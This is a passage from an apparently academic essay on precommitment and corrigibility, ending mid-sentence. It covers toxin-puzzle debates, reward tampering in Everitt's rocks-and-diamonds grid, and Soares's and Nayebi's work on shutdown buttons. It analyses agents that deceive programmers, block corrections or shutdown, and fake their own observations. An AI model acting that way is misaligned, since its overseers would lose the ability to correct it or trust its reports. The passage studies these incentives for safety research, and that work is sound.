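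Gauthier thinks an agent should keep a commitment if and only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had never committed itself. In the tampering example, the period-1 self is in the neighbour's position, since it will leave the task with its successor only if it expects the successor to finish. Finishing is worth 5 to the period-2 self, and a handover would have given it 4.5, so it finishes. If the payoff for the task had unexpectedly dropped from 10 to 8, finishing would be worth 4 and the agent could drop the plan.

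The same test rules out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who had to carry it out. Even if such a threat were very likely to work, carrying it out after it failed would leave her worse off than if she had never threatened anyone. She would therefore not carry it out, and because she knows this, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier concedes here that he missed this limit in earlier papers defending the rationality of deterrence.

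### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983) had already devised a hard case for views like this in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if it finds that you do, the money will be in your account the next morning, hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin.

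The hard part is forming the intention. Tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know this now, and if you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids the obvious devices, such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you back out. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting constrain our intentions much as our evidence constrains our beliefs, so we can't intend something just because intending it would benefit us.

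Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention and then drink. He asks us to imagine that a device is permitted. You spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and a time lock releases the toxin at eight. Most people would accept that for a million dollars. He argues that it is surely better to make up your mind to drink and skip the night on the couch. This argument for resolve over devices assumes that you can make up your mind to drink, which Kavka's puzzle puts in doubt.

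Other philosophers dispute the claim that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that neither Gauthier's argument nor an appeal to promises made to oneself can support this claim. MacIntosh (2022) thinks an agent in Gauthier's situations has to revise its aims so that it cares more about keeping promises than about its original goals. That would work, but rewriting one's preferences is itself a precommitment device.

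The toxin puzzle is a harder case for keeping to a plan than most temptations, because the whole benefit comes from intending to drink the toxin and none from drinking it. An agent tempted to tamper in period 2 can still get the payoff of 10, but only by finishing the task. This gives it a reason to finish, although its weights at that moment give it a stronger reason to tamper. So someone who thinks it irrational to drink the toxin can still think it reasonable to finish the task.

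### Binding is different from deciding

Another possibility is that the later self doesn't choose at all. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses a story about Eve to show how much this could matter. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one after another, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. She can safely eat any finite number, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple.

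Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore does better to take each piece she is offered, and ends up taking them all. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help if she remains free to revise the plan and her present choice has no influence on her later ones, because she then has the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take the first.

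Eve needs the power to bind herself, so that her choice now causes and settles her later choices. She could do this by forming a plan and making herself into someone who follows it without reflection. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares a bound agent to an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. McClennen's agent, by contrast, considers both options in period 2 and chooses the one it planned. Arntzenius and his co-authors can therefore agree that it is advantageous to be an agent that sticks to plans, without accepting that it is ever rational to choose an option one expects to be worse.

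Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) conclude that agents who come to harm because they can't bind themselves lack an ability but aren't irrational. Meacham (2010) disagrees in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He thinks that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster whenever they can't bind themselves, this may well count against the rule.

Binding also has to be very reliable in Eve's case. If she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. Finite problems don't require such reliable binding. If binding failed 10% of the time in the tampering example, keeping the task would still be worth 4.9 in period 1, more than the 4.5 for handing it over.

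Binding works by causing the later behaviour, so it is itself a device, located inside the agent. It has the same weakness as a lock in a program's own code.

### Intentions and resolutions

People keep to plans without turning into automata. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines a modern Ulysses walking home from the office past his favourite bar, the Sirens. He wants to have dinner with Penelope, but he knows that he will want to join his friends when they call out. Elster would advise him to take another route. The philosopher Scott Shapiro holds that no detour is necessary, because a genuine decision to go home already removes the bar from Ulysses's options. Verbeek objects that this would make deciding a perfect cure for weakness of will. It would also mean that nobody ever breaks a genuine decision, and people obviously do.

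Verbeek relies instead on Michael Bratman's theory of plans. People have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some questions early. A plan then filters their options, making some inadmissible though still physically possible, and the question stays closed unless new information turns up. Ulysses has a further reason to decide early, because he doesn't trust the judgement he will have outside the bar. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that slightly older boys don't. Mark expects his preferences to change but has no reason to think the new ones will be mistaken, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life.

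Bratman adds a further test. As MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes describe it, the agent should be glad at the end of the plan if it followed through and regret it if it didn't. The agent in the tampering example passes, because in period 3, with the 8 already spent, it would be sorry to have no 10. The toxin drinker seems to fail, since she would be just as rich if she had poured the toxin away. Unlike Gauthier's argument, then, the test distinguishes ordinary self-control from Kavka's puzzle. But Bratman accepts, in *Rational Planning Agency*, that the usefulness of being a planner doesn't fully explain why a plan should have force in a particular case, which is close to the question the agent was left asking in period 2.

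Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to withstand desires they expect to have, along with a second intention not to let those desires deflect them. It works mainly by keeping the person from reconsidering. Temptation tends to change people's judgement as well as their desires, so if they do reconsider, they will probably decide to give in. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, similarly distinguishes resolutions from intentions that we can revise on a whim. A machine could also avoid reconsidering by not recalculating its plan at every step. The agents in the formal models always recalculate, so they can't keep a resolution in this way.

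### Personal rules

Ainslie doubts that willpower is a special strength separate from the motives a person is weighing. He proposes that people can resist a temptation, even while attending to it, by following personal rules under which each choice is evidence about later ones. A smoker who has one cigarette today learns that she will probably have one tomorrow, so she stands to lose her whole prospect of quitting.

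The tampering example shows how this could work. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between tampering, which gives it 8 at once, and honesty, which gives it 10 a period later. It values any later reward at half, so on a single occasion it prefers the 8 to a delayed 10 that is worth only 5 to it today. If it expects to act on the next n occasions as it acts now, each later 10 adds 5 to the value of honesty and each later 8 adds 4 to the value of tampering. Honesty is then worth 5 + 5n and tampering 8 + 4n, so the agent prefers honesty when n is more than 3. If tampering today raised the probability of tampering on each later occasion by only 30 percentage points, the agent would need more than ten further occasions to prefer honesty.

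The rule doesn't require the agent to choose anything it disprefers, so the standard objection doesn't apply, but the rule has other weaknesses. On the last occasion, only that one choice is at stake, so the agent will tamper. If the agent knows which occasion will be the last, then on the one before it, too, only the current choice is at stake, and the rule can unravel from the end as the cinema-goer's patience did. The agent may also persuade itself that today is an exception and that its choice today is no sign of what it will do later. Finally, the rule doesn't cover a single, irreversible act of tampering, which isn't part of a series, unless the agent takes that act as a sign of how it will treat its plans in general.

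### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would make resolve part of how an agent decides. A policy here is a complete list of what to do after each possible observation. An updateless agent works out which policy has the best expected results, judged before it has observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for its situation. It doesn't need to bind itself, because it already acts as a bound agent would. Functional decision theory, a close relative, gives similar advice in many of the same cases.

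The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if a good predictor expected you to take only the opaque one. Anyone who could commit before the prediction should commit to taking only the opaque box. An updateless agent takes only that box even if it never had the chance to commit. McClennen's view may already allow for this. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of Piper's book, argues that his view lets an agent act on what it would have resolved if it had considered the matter earlier.

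Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone sensible takes both boxes in the new problem, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. He argues that nobody can say which disposition earns more without knowing which problem is more common. One of his readers answered that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, but it makes the case for the disposition to one-box depend on facts about the world.

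In the tampering example, an agent choosing its policy in period 1 would choose to finish, and it would do so in period 2 provided it still used period 1's weights. The theory was mainly a response to changes in what an agent knows, and going back to an earlier state of knowledge doesn't settle which period's weights to use. A real agent also has no obvious first moment to go back to, so someone has to pick one, and the policy can depend on that choice.

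### When the objective has been replaced

So far the later self has still wanted the 10, though not enough to keep to the plan. Suppose instead that a fault has given the agent a different objective by period 2. The earlier plan's remaining authority then depends on what the fault left intact.

If the change is temporary, most of these accounts still apply, at least in part. Ulysses will again want to get home once the song is over. He would then be glad to have rowed on and sorry to have stopped, so he passes Bratman's test. But while the song lasts he may not care how he will feel later, so he has to treat the question as closed or be held by a rope.

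In another case, the agent permanently loses its old goal but still cares about being an agent that keeps its plans. Kavka allowed for such people when he wrote that a promise to yourself could help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one. An agent like this may carry out a plan whose purpose no longer interests it, because its concern for keeping plans is a part of its objective that has survived. That concern would also have to extend to plans made by a predecessor with different goals, and a fault that can overwrite the goal may overwrite the concern too.

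A later self that cares about neither is much harder to persuade. Gauthier explicitly set aside changes of mind that result from altered values. The earlier self has the distrust that justified Verbeek's Ulysses, but the later self may regard the change as Mark will regard his at sixteen. It won't regret breaking the plan, so Bratman's test gives it no reason to follow through. It would welcome the further lapses that Ainslie forecasts. An updateless agent that applied its new utility function would choose the policy that function ranks highest. Kavka's point also applies to the earlier self, which can't sincerely intend to finish the task if it expects to have no reason to do so.

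Habits and binding could still work, because neither depends on what the agent wants. If the fault changed the agent's goals but not its habit of leaving settled questions alone, the agent might keep to the old plan for some time, as Schwarz's automaton does, until something prompted it to reconsider.

Defenders of resolve have a better reply. Gauthier's farmer cares nothing for his neighbour's crops but, on Gauthier's view, still has reason to keep his bargain to help with them. So a later self may have reason to keep to the plan even if it is indifferent to the old goal. Keeping bargains could be part of how an agent decides rather than what it wants, and a fault that replaced the agent's objective might leave that way of deciding intact. The earlier and later selves could then have something to trade. Suppose an agent that foresees the change can either stop working beforehand or carry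 on.

| What happens | Value by the old objective | Value by the new objective |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops before the change | 6 | 0 |
| It carries on, and the later self keeps the plan but spends its spare time on the new goal | 9 | 2 |
| It carries on, and the later self drops the plan | 0 | 10 |

If the earlier self expects its successor to drop the plan, the earlier self will stop, and the new objective will get nothing. Both objectives do better if the successor keeps the plan, so McClennen's and Gauthier's conditions both hold. An updateless successor that chose its policy from a standpoint before the earlier self's decision would also keep the plan, if the earlier self could predict that policy.

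The plan has to offer the later self something of value under its new objective, which it wouldn't if the 2 in the table were 0. The earlier self also has to foresee that objective well enough to know what to offer, which it can't do if it fears an unknown fault. Whether to keep to the plan is still a question for the later self, and a harder one, since it is already running and could now take 10 instead of 2. It never gave an assurance itself, and it has the chance to take 10 only because it was predicted not to.

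The earlier self therefore has to estimate the probability q that its successor will keep the bargain. By the old objective, carrying on is worth 9q and stopping is worth 6, so the earlier self should carry on only if q is above two-thirds.

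## Guarding the objective without blocking correction

An agent that protects its objective protects it from everyone, including people with good reason to change it. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives three reasons. The developers may have specified the goal badly, as when a program that seeks users' approval ends up flattering them. The agent may have learned the wrong lesson from good training examples, or the developers may change their minds.

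The realistic chess program from earlier would lose 4.5, by its present utility function, if an intruder replaced that function, so a lock against a 2% risk of this was worth 0.09 to it. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that its designers will change the function to make it teach beginners instead of beating them. By its present function, it would lose the same 4.5. A lock that keeps everyone out is now worth 7% of 4.5, or 0.315, while a lock to which the designers hold a key is still worth 0.09. The program would choose the lock without a key, and would give up as much as 0.225 to have the designers' key destroyed.

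Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent maximizing U judges a change to U* by U, even if it knows its programmers intended U*. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by deceiving them. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite this incentive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

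### Rocks and diamonds

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a small grid world. An agent walks around pushing rocks and diamonds, and at each step it earns

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two Θs are each set to either +1 or −1, and each flips when the agent stands on its square on the grid. If the agent crosses another square, occupied by a user, the user sets both Θs to the values the designers intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with these values reversed.

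| Goal area contains | Reward at the start | Reward after the user's correction | Reward with both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Avoiding the user and stepping on the settings both count as tampering.

Everitt and colleagues analyse each design with a causal influence diagram, which shows actions, states, reward functions and rewards as points, with an arrow from each point to any other it can directly affect. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximize. The absence of a chain therefore rules out the incentive, but the presence of one doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

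For a standard reward maximizer, one chain runs from its action to the next reward function and from there straight to the next reward. Claim 1 in the paper is that such an agent may have a reason to tamper. In the grid it sets both numbers to +1 and then delivers rocks and diamonds alike. (It would have no reason to tamper if its reward function already gave every state the maximum.)

The TI-considering agent judges the future by its present reward function, which breaks that chain. A longer chain remains, because the next reward function affects the agent's next action, which affects the next state, which the agent judges by its present function. The agent therefore walks around the user, leaves the settings unchanged and delivers rocks. This is the realistic agent of Theorem 16, and here it preserves a mistake by protecting its objective. Claim 2 states that the agent's only possible reason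 to influence its reward function is to preserve that function.

The TI-ignoring agent also uses its current reward function, but it plans as if it will use that function to choose all its later actions too. In this plan, the next reward function doesn't affect anything the agent is maximizing, so by Claim 3 the agent has no reason to influence it either way. The agent sets off to collect rocks, crosses the user's square, and from then on collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

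That success depends partly on the layout, because the user stands on the agent's shortest route and avoiding the user would take extra steps. Although the agent doesn't resist the user, it also doesn't seek the user out, so if the user stood a few squares to one side, it would walk straight to the rocks and never receive the correction.

Claim 2 needs three assumptions, which together make up modification-independence in the 2016 paper. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world works. It must also score states of the world, not reward functions. Omohundro's exceptions violate the first or the third assumption. The second fails if the agent can learn something by changing the function and seeing how the user reacts. Claim 3 needs only the first and third assumptions, because a TI-ignoring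 agent plans as if it will never look at its later reward functions.

### Protection from accidents or openness to users

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. Suppose a good reward function is worth 10 to the designers and a bad one is worth nothing. The initial function is bad with probability w, and users would correct it if they could. An agent that doesn't protect its function will damage it by accident with probability a. The TI-considering agent is then worth 10(1 − w) and the TI-ignoring agent 10(1 − a), so the designers should prefer the TI-ignoring agent if an accident is less likely than a bad initial function.

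If users can repair accidental damage, the comparison favours the TI-ignoring agent even more, since only accidents that also cut off the users would count against it. The possibility of an intruder shifts the comparison against the TI-ignoring agent, which is as indifferent to an intruder's update as to the user's.

Both designs can also waste effort. If the function changes halfway through, the agent may spend its remaining time removing the rocks it has just delivered.

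### Learning what the users want

Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections. It treats the user's updates as the output of a learning process, which the designers set up so that none of the agent's actions can change the result the agent should expect. Everitt and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, a term from later work by Stuart Armstrong, and describe two versions.

A direct learner tries to maximize the intended reward function, which it can't observe, and uses the user's actions as evidence about it. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained a source of updates that the agent knew was untrustworthy, the agent would disregard it. This is the only design so far that treats correction and corruption differently for the right reason, which is that only correction gives the agent information about what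 the user wants.

A counterfactual learner instead estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the example, this policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user behaves can work out that the user would have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, because its reward function depends on what would have happened under the harmless policy.

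Under Claims 4 and 5, the only reason these agents can have to influence the user's data or the reward function is to make it more informative. For the direct learner, this requires versions of the same three assumptions, applied to the user's data. The guarantee is weaker than the TI-ignoring agent's because seeking information can be harmful. For example, an agent might interrogate the user by force. But a learner that expects its objective to change can plan for several possible objectives at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

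Each version can also ignore a genuine correction. The direct learner ignores an update it judges uninformative, and the counterfactual learner ignores one the user would not have made under the harmless policy. For example, if the harmless policy is to stand beside the user, the counterfactual learner may ignore a correction to a problem that only the agent's actual work exposed.

### A sound reward function with false information

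None of these designs prevents reward-input tampering by itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. As with the realistic chess program that reports false wins, judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent this.

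Fake observations that fool the reward program also blind the agent if the two share a camera, which gives the agent some reason to avoid them. That reason disappears if the reward program has its own camera, because the agent can then fool it without blocking its own view.

One solution is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, a reward function exists that gives reward only for that sequence. In the example, it would reward the agent for moving one step up, one step right, and then stopping. But designers who already knew the right sequence could program it directly.

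The more practical proposal develops Hibbard's idea of calculating utility from the agent's model of the world, so the reward program reads the agent's beliefs instead of its camera images. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera can still believe that the real diamond is elsewhere, and it needs that belief to predict what it will see when the picture comes off.

When rewards depend on the agent's beliefs, the conflict between protection and correction also extends to the agent's model. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is on the left as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still interprets these numbers the old way would reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its model, even against training that would improve it, unless it can update the reward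 program to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based rewards with the TI-ignoring design, which under their assumptions removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering. The reward program must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

### Agents that steer their own lessons

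A learner can also corrupt its objective by choosing which lessons to receive. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. The agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask its programmers before choosing.

Suppose an agent's values are split equally between making cakes and causing deaths, and it can ask which to pursue before either making one cake or causing three deaths. If it judges every outcome by its present values, it shouldn't ask. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to make one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it instead judges each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is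 worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

This repair fails if the agent can guess the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while not asking would keep its values divided and let it get 1.5 from three deaths, so it deliberately avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to ask and would give something up to make sure it heard the answer.

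An agent that knows it will come to believe something should believe it already. Armstrong bases a condition on this principle, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this condition, no action may change the average probability that the agent expects to assign to any utility function being correct. The agent can still learn, because hearing an answer may raise or lower the probability it actually assigns.

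Even this condition is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one option or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make, and a reliable source is about to say that the right option is the harder one. The probabilities of cake and death both stay at one half, so the condition holds. But hearing the message lowers the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it will avoid the source. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact. He doesn't know how to build such an agent, and suspects the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

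*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies a related condition to faked rewards. In one example, a chess program gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. If the program loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second function fits the evidence, so the program values losing at 1. The solution is to allow only actions for which the reward the program expects to observe matches the reward predicted by its beliefs about utility functions. Under that constraint, losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. The result covers only one action followed by one reward, and the constraint doesn't stop somebody else from rigging the sensor.

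An agent that learns its values from people could also corrupt its objective by influencing those people. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing whether the agent would assign positive expected utility to pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. Many value learners would. The post's remedy resembles the counterfactual learner. The agent predicts future updates with a model that leaves out its influence on them, even though it knows that influence is real.

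### Paying an agent not to mind

Armstrong also offers a more direct method, which is to compensate the agent for the change. When an authorized signal tells it to replace utility function u with v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

plus a constant. Suppose the agent expects 10 from u if nothing changes and 3 from v if the change goes through. After the change it maximizes v − 3 + 10, which it expects to be worth 10. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to block the change or to bring it about. Until the signal arrives it acts purely on u, and afterwards purely on v.

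Armstrong's scheme compensates the agent only for changes made in the prescribed way, and he wants it to keep resisting all others. This comes close to what a guarded but correctable agent needs. However, the designers have to define the authorized signal, and the agent will not resist an intruder who can send it. The agent will also sacrifice anything it may later value for the smallest gain by its present function. In the grid, it would smash the diamond to deliver a rock one step sooner.

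Soares and colleagues examine this method for the bluntest correction, a shutdown button. They want a utility function that makes the agent

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it or cause others to press it;
- build only successors that also obey it;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work because it won't always match the value of normal work. If normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, the agent has a reason to disable the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 15, it has a reason to behave alarmingly until somebody presses the button. Compensation keeps the two values equal as circumstances change, but it has two other faults.

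The first problem concerns the agent's successors. The compensated agent values an action only by what it would achieve if nobody pressed the button. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't sacrifice anything, however small, to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. A restraint that keeps an agent correctable has to survive when the agent rewrites itself, and this agent would sacrifice nothing to preserve it.

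The second fault is that the agent may try to manage the news. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects to get 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

Soares and colleagues also reject the obvious fix of adding penalties for deception and for disabling the button. An agent with a reason to deceive would search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, and they think it unwise to run such a search even if it will probably fail. They concluded in 2015 that the problem was wide open. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later constructed agents that satisfy all five requirements and a sixth, but also gave a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than one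 would like. Others have narrowed the problem. Elliott Thornley's influential 2024 version, as described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, requires only that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, leave the button alone and otherwise work competently. It no longer requires the agent to be honest, repair broken safety measures or preserve them as the system evolves.

### Ranking safety above the task

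*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), presented at a AAAI workshop in January 2026, begins by proving that an agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can't satisfy all five requirements if some action would permanently replace its later rewards with much larger ones. The proof assumes that the agent counts the replaced rewards as its own, so the agent tampers for the same reason as the hedonistic chess program.

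Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five scores: for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. It adds them up with weights large enough that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 would satisfy the conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any side effect costs at least half a point before weighting. An agent that acts without approval loses 10 and can gain at most 6 for honesty and 1 for the task, for a total of −3. An agent that waits gains 10 and in the worst case loses 6, 5 and 1, for a total of −2. Waiting is therefore always better. (The weighted sum is still a single number, so the improvement comes from what that number rewards.)

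In a single round, the best policy for this agent is provably to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds if the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. The upper bound on the probability of a failure is proportional to the size of the errors multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. With γ = 0.4, this sum is about 6,400 after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. Discounting lets mistakes grow here much as it did for Tětek's self-modifying agents. If γ is 0.5 or more, larger weights alone can't meet the theorem's conditions, so the designers would also have to cap the rewards.

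The agent's successors are corrigible because the design copies the five scores into each of them. If an attacker overwrites the scores, this guarantee no longer holds. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, and auditors can check such an agent's behaviour only over a limited number of steps. This is a strong reason to guard the scores beforehand. The workshop version of Nayebi's paper includes a penalty for any action that changes them or gets a human to change them.

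That penalty seems to bring the original conflict back. It depends on how far the outcome differs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for a correction that the humans were going to make anyway. But if the agent notices a fault in its own scores that the humans will fix only if it tells them, telling them would incur the penalty. Staying silent would not count as a lie, even though Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent at least to report a broken safety measure.

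The safety of an obedient agent also depends on its overseer's judgment. Nayebi shows that a fully corrigible agent does harm if the human approves every harmful action it proposes.

### Can uncertainty do both jobs?

Suppose a direct learner thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants rocks and a 40% chance that the user wants diamonds. Delivering the right thing is worth 10 and the wrong thing −10. If the agent acts now, it delivers rocks, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it can ask the user first, it gets 10. The user's answer is therefore worth 8, and the agent should give up as much as 8 to keep the user able to answer or to stop someone from replacing the answer with noise. The same motive can thus lead an agent to welcome correction and resist corruption, and this agent would prefer a precommitment device that the user can override.

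*The Veto Variable* similarly contrasts two kinds of agent. An agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees nothing to learn from being overruled, treats the human power to overrule it as a cost. An agent that is uncertain about its goal can prefer to defer, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are reasonably rational.

The agent's reason to listen to the user weakens as it learns. If its probability for rocks is p, the user's answer is worth 20(1 − p), which falls from 8 at 60% to 0.2 at 99%. This is appropriate if the agent is right, but an agent that has become confident by mistake has lost most of its reason to listen when it needs correcting.

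A more serious objection is that an agent that misjudges how reliable its evidence is can ignore genuine corrections or obey forged ones. Suppose an agent is collecting rocks but thinks there is a 40% chance that it should collect diamonds instead, and a message tells it to switch. If it believes that such messages are right 90% of the time, that probability rises to about 86%, and it obeys. If it wrongly believes that they are right only half the time, the probability stays at 40%, and it keeps collecting rocks even though the correction is genuine. If it trusts such messages and mistakes a forgery for one of them, it obeys the forger.

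Experience may not fix this because, as Everitt and colleagues explain, the agent never observes the intended reward function and so can't check how well the user's messages reflect it. The designers have to specify how the two are related. One suggestion is to assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but a message the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption. The counterfactual learner avoids this problem because it can learn from experience how users update the reward function, as long as they would behave the same way in the imagined case.

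Uncertainty also doesn't help if the mistake is in the rule for learning. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent meant to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain only about which drug to use, so it would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist being switched off to stop the drugging. A learner that assumes the user has always wanted the same thing may also dismiss a new instruction as an error when the user has changed their mind.

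As a backstop, Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about its own learning process. The agent then learns from the user and guards the evidence, but has no reason to stop the user from replacing the way it learns. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the learning process with one that just returns the current reward function, which leaves an ordinary TI-ignoring agent. However, the agent also won't guard the learning process against anyone else.

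Something outside the agent would have to do that. A contract like the Airlock's could forbid any change to the learning process without the developers' signature. The original chess program would prefer a contract without that exception, so either its designers must impose the contract or the agent must already be uncertain enough to want it. Someone must also decide whose signature counts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that developers, operators and users may all have claims on an agent and may disagree. It calls an agent corrigible if it defers to legitimate authority and submissive if it follows anybody's instructions, and it regards building a corrigible agent that isn't submissive as an unsolved problem.

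## What binding costs, and what trials with people found

A binding commitment that protects an agent's objectives from corruption also prevents the agent from changing course when it has good reason to. Strotz argued that people rarely precommit because they are unsure whether such reasons will arise.

### Commitment against flexibility

In an invented example, an agent can ban all departures from its plan. Without the ban, there is a 0.25 chance that it will lapse and lose 8, and a 0.3 chance that departing from the plan will turn out to be right and gain it G. The ban prevents an average loss of 0.25 × 8 = 2 but gives up an average gain of 0.3G, so the agent is better off with it when G is below about 6.7. If G is 5, the agent gives up 1.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead on average, but if G is 7, it gives up 2.1 and would do better without the ban.

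A more selective device can beat the ban in both cases. Suppose it stops 80% of lapses but blocks only a quarter of the good departures. It saves 1.6 and gives up 0.075G, which leaves the agent about 1.2 ahead when G is 5 and about 1.1 ahead when G is 7. Such a device is hard to build because often only the later self knows whether there is a good reason to depart from the plan, and the later self is also the one that lapses.

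*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) works out which options an agent in this position should remove. In its model, a person divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Before choosing, she learns how badly she needs money now, measured by θ, which averages 1. Her earlier self wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are her satisfaction from spending and from saving. When the time comes, she will instead maximize θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1. Nobody else can observe θ. If someone could, she could sign a contract tying her spending to her needs, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility.

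The later self with need θ spends what the earlier self would want her to spend if her need were θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and needs never exceed 1.5. A later self with a need of 1 spends as if it were 1.25, which is too much, but the earlier self would approve of that amount if the need really were 1.25. A later self with a need of 1.3 spends as if it were 1.625, which is more than the earlier self would approve of for any possible need. When needs are this high, free choice only changes how much she overspends. Amador and colleagues prove that the best device therefore always makes everyone above some level of need save the same amount, as a minimum-savings rule does.

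The minimum is easy to calculate if we assume that the person has 100 to divide, all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, and both kinds of satisfaction are logarithmic.

| β | Minimum saving | Share of cases in which the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100% |

When β is 0.8, the minimum of 44 binds whenever the person's need is above 1. It equals what the earlier self would save if she knew only that her need was above 1. When her need is smaller, the later self saves more than the minimum without being forced to, though a little less than the earlier self would like. As β falls and temptation grows, the minimum rises and binds more often, until at β = 0.5 she has no discretion left.

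A minimum is always part of the best device, but it is the whole of it only under a further condition. If f(θ) is the probability density of needs and f′(θ) is its slope, the condition is

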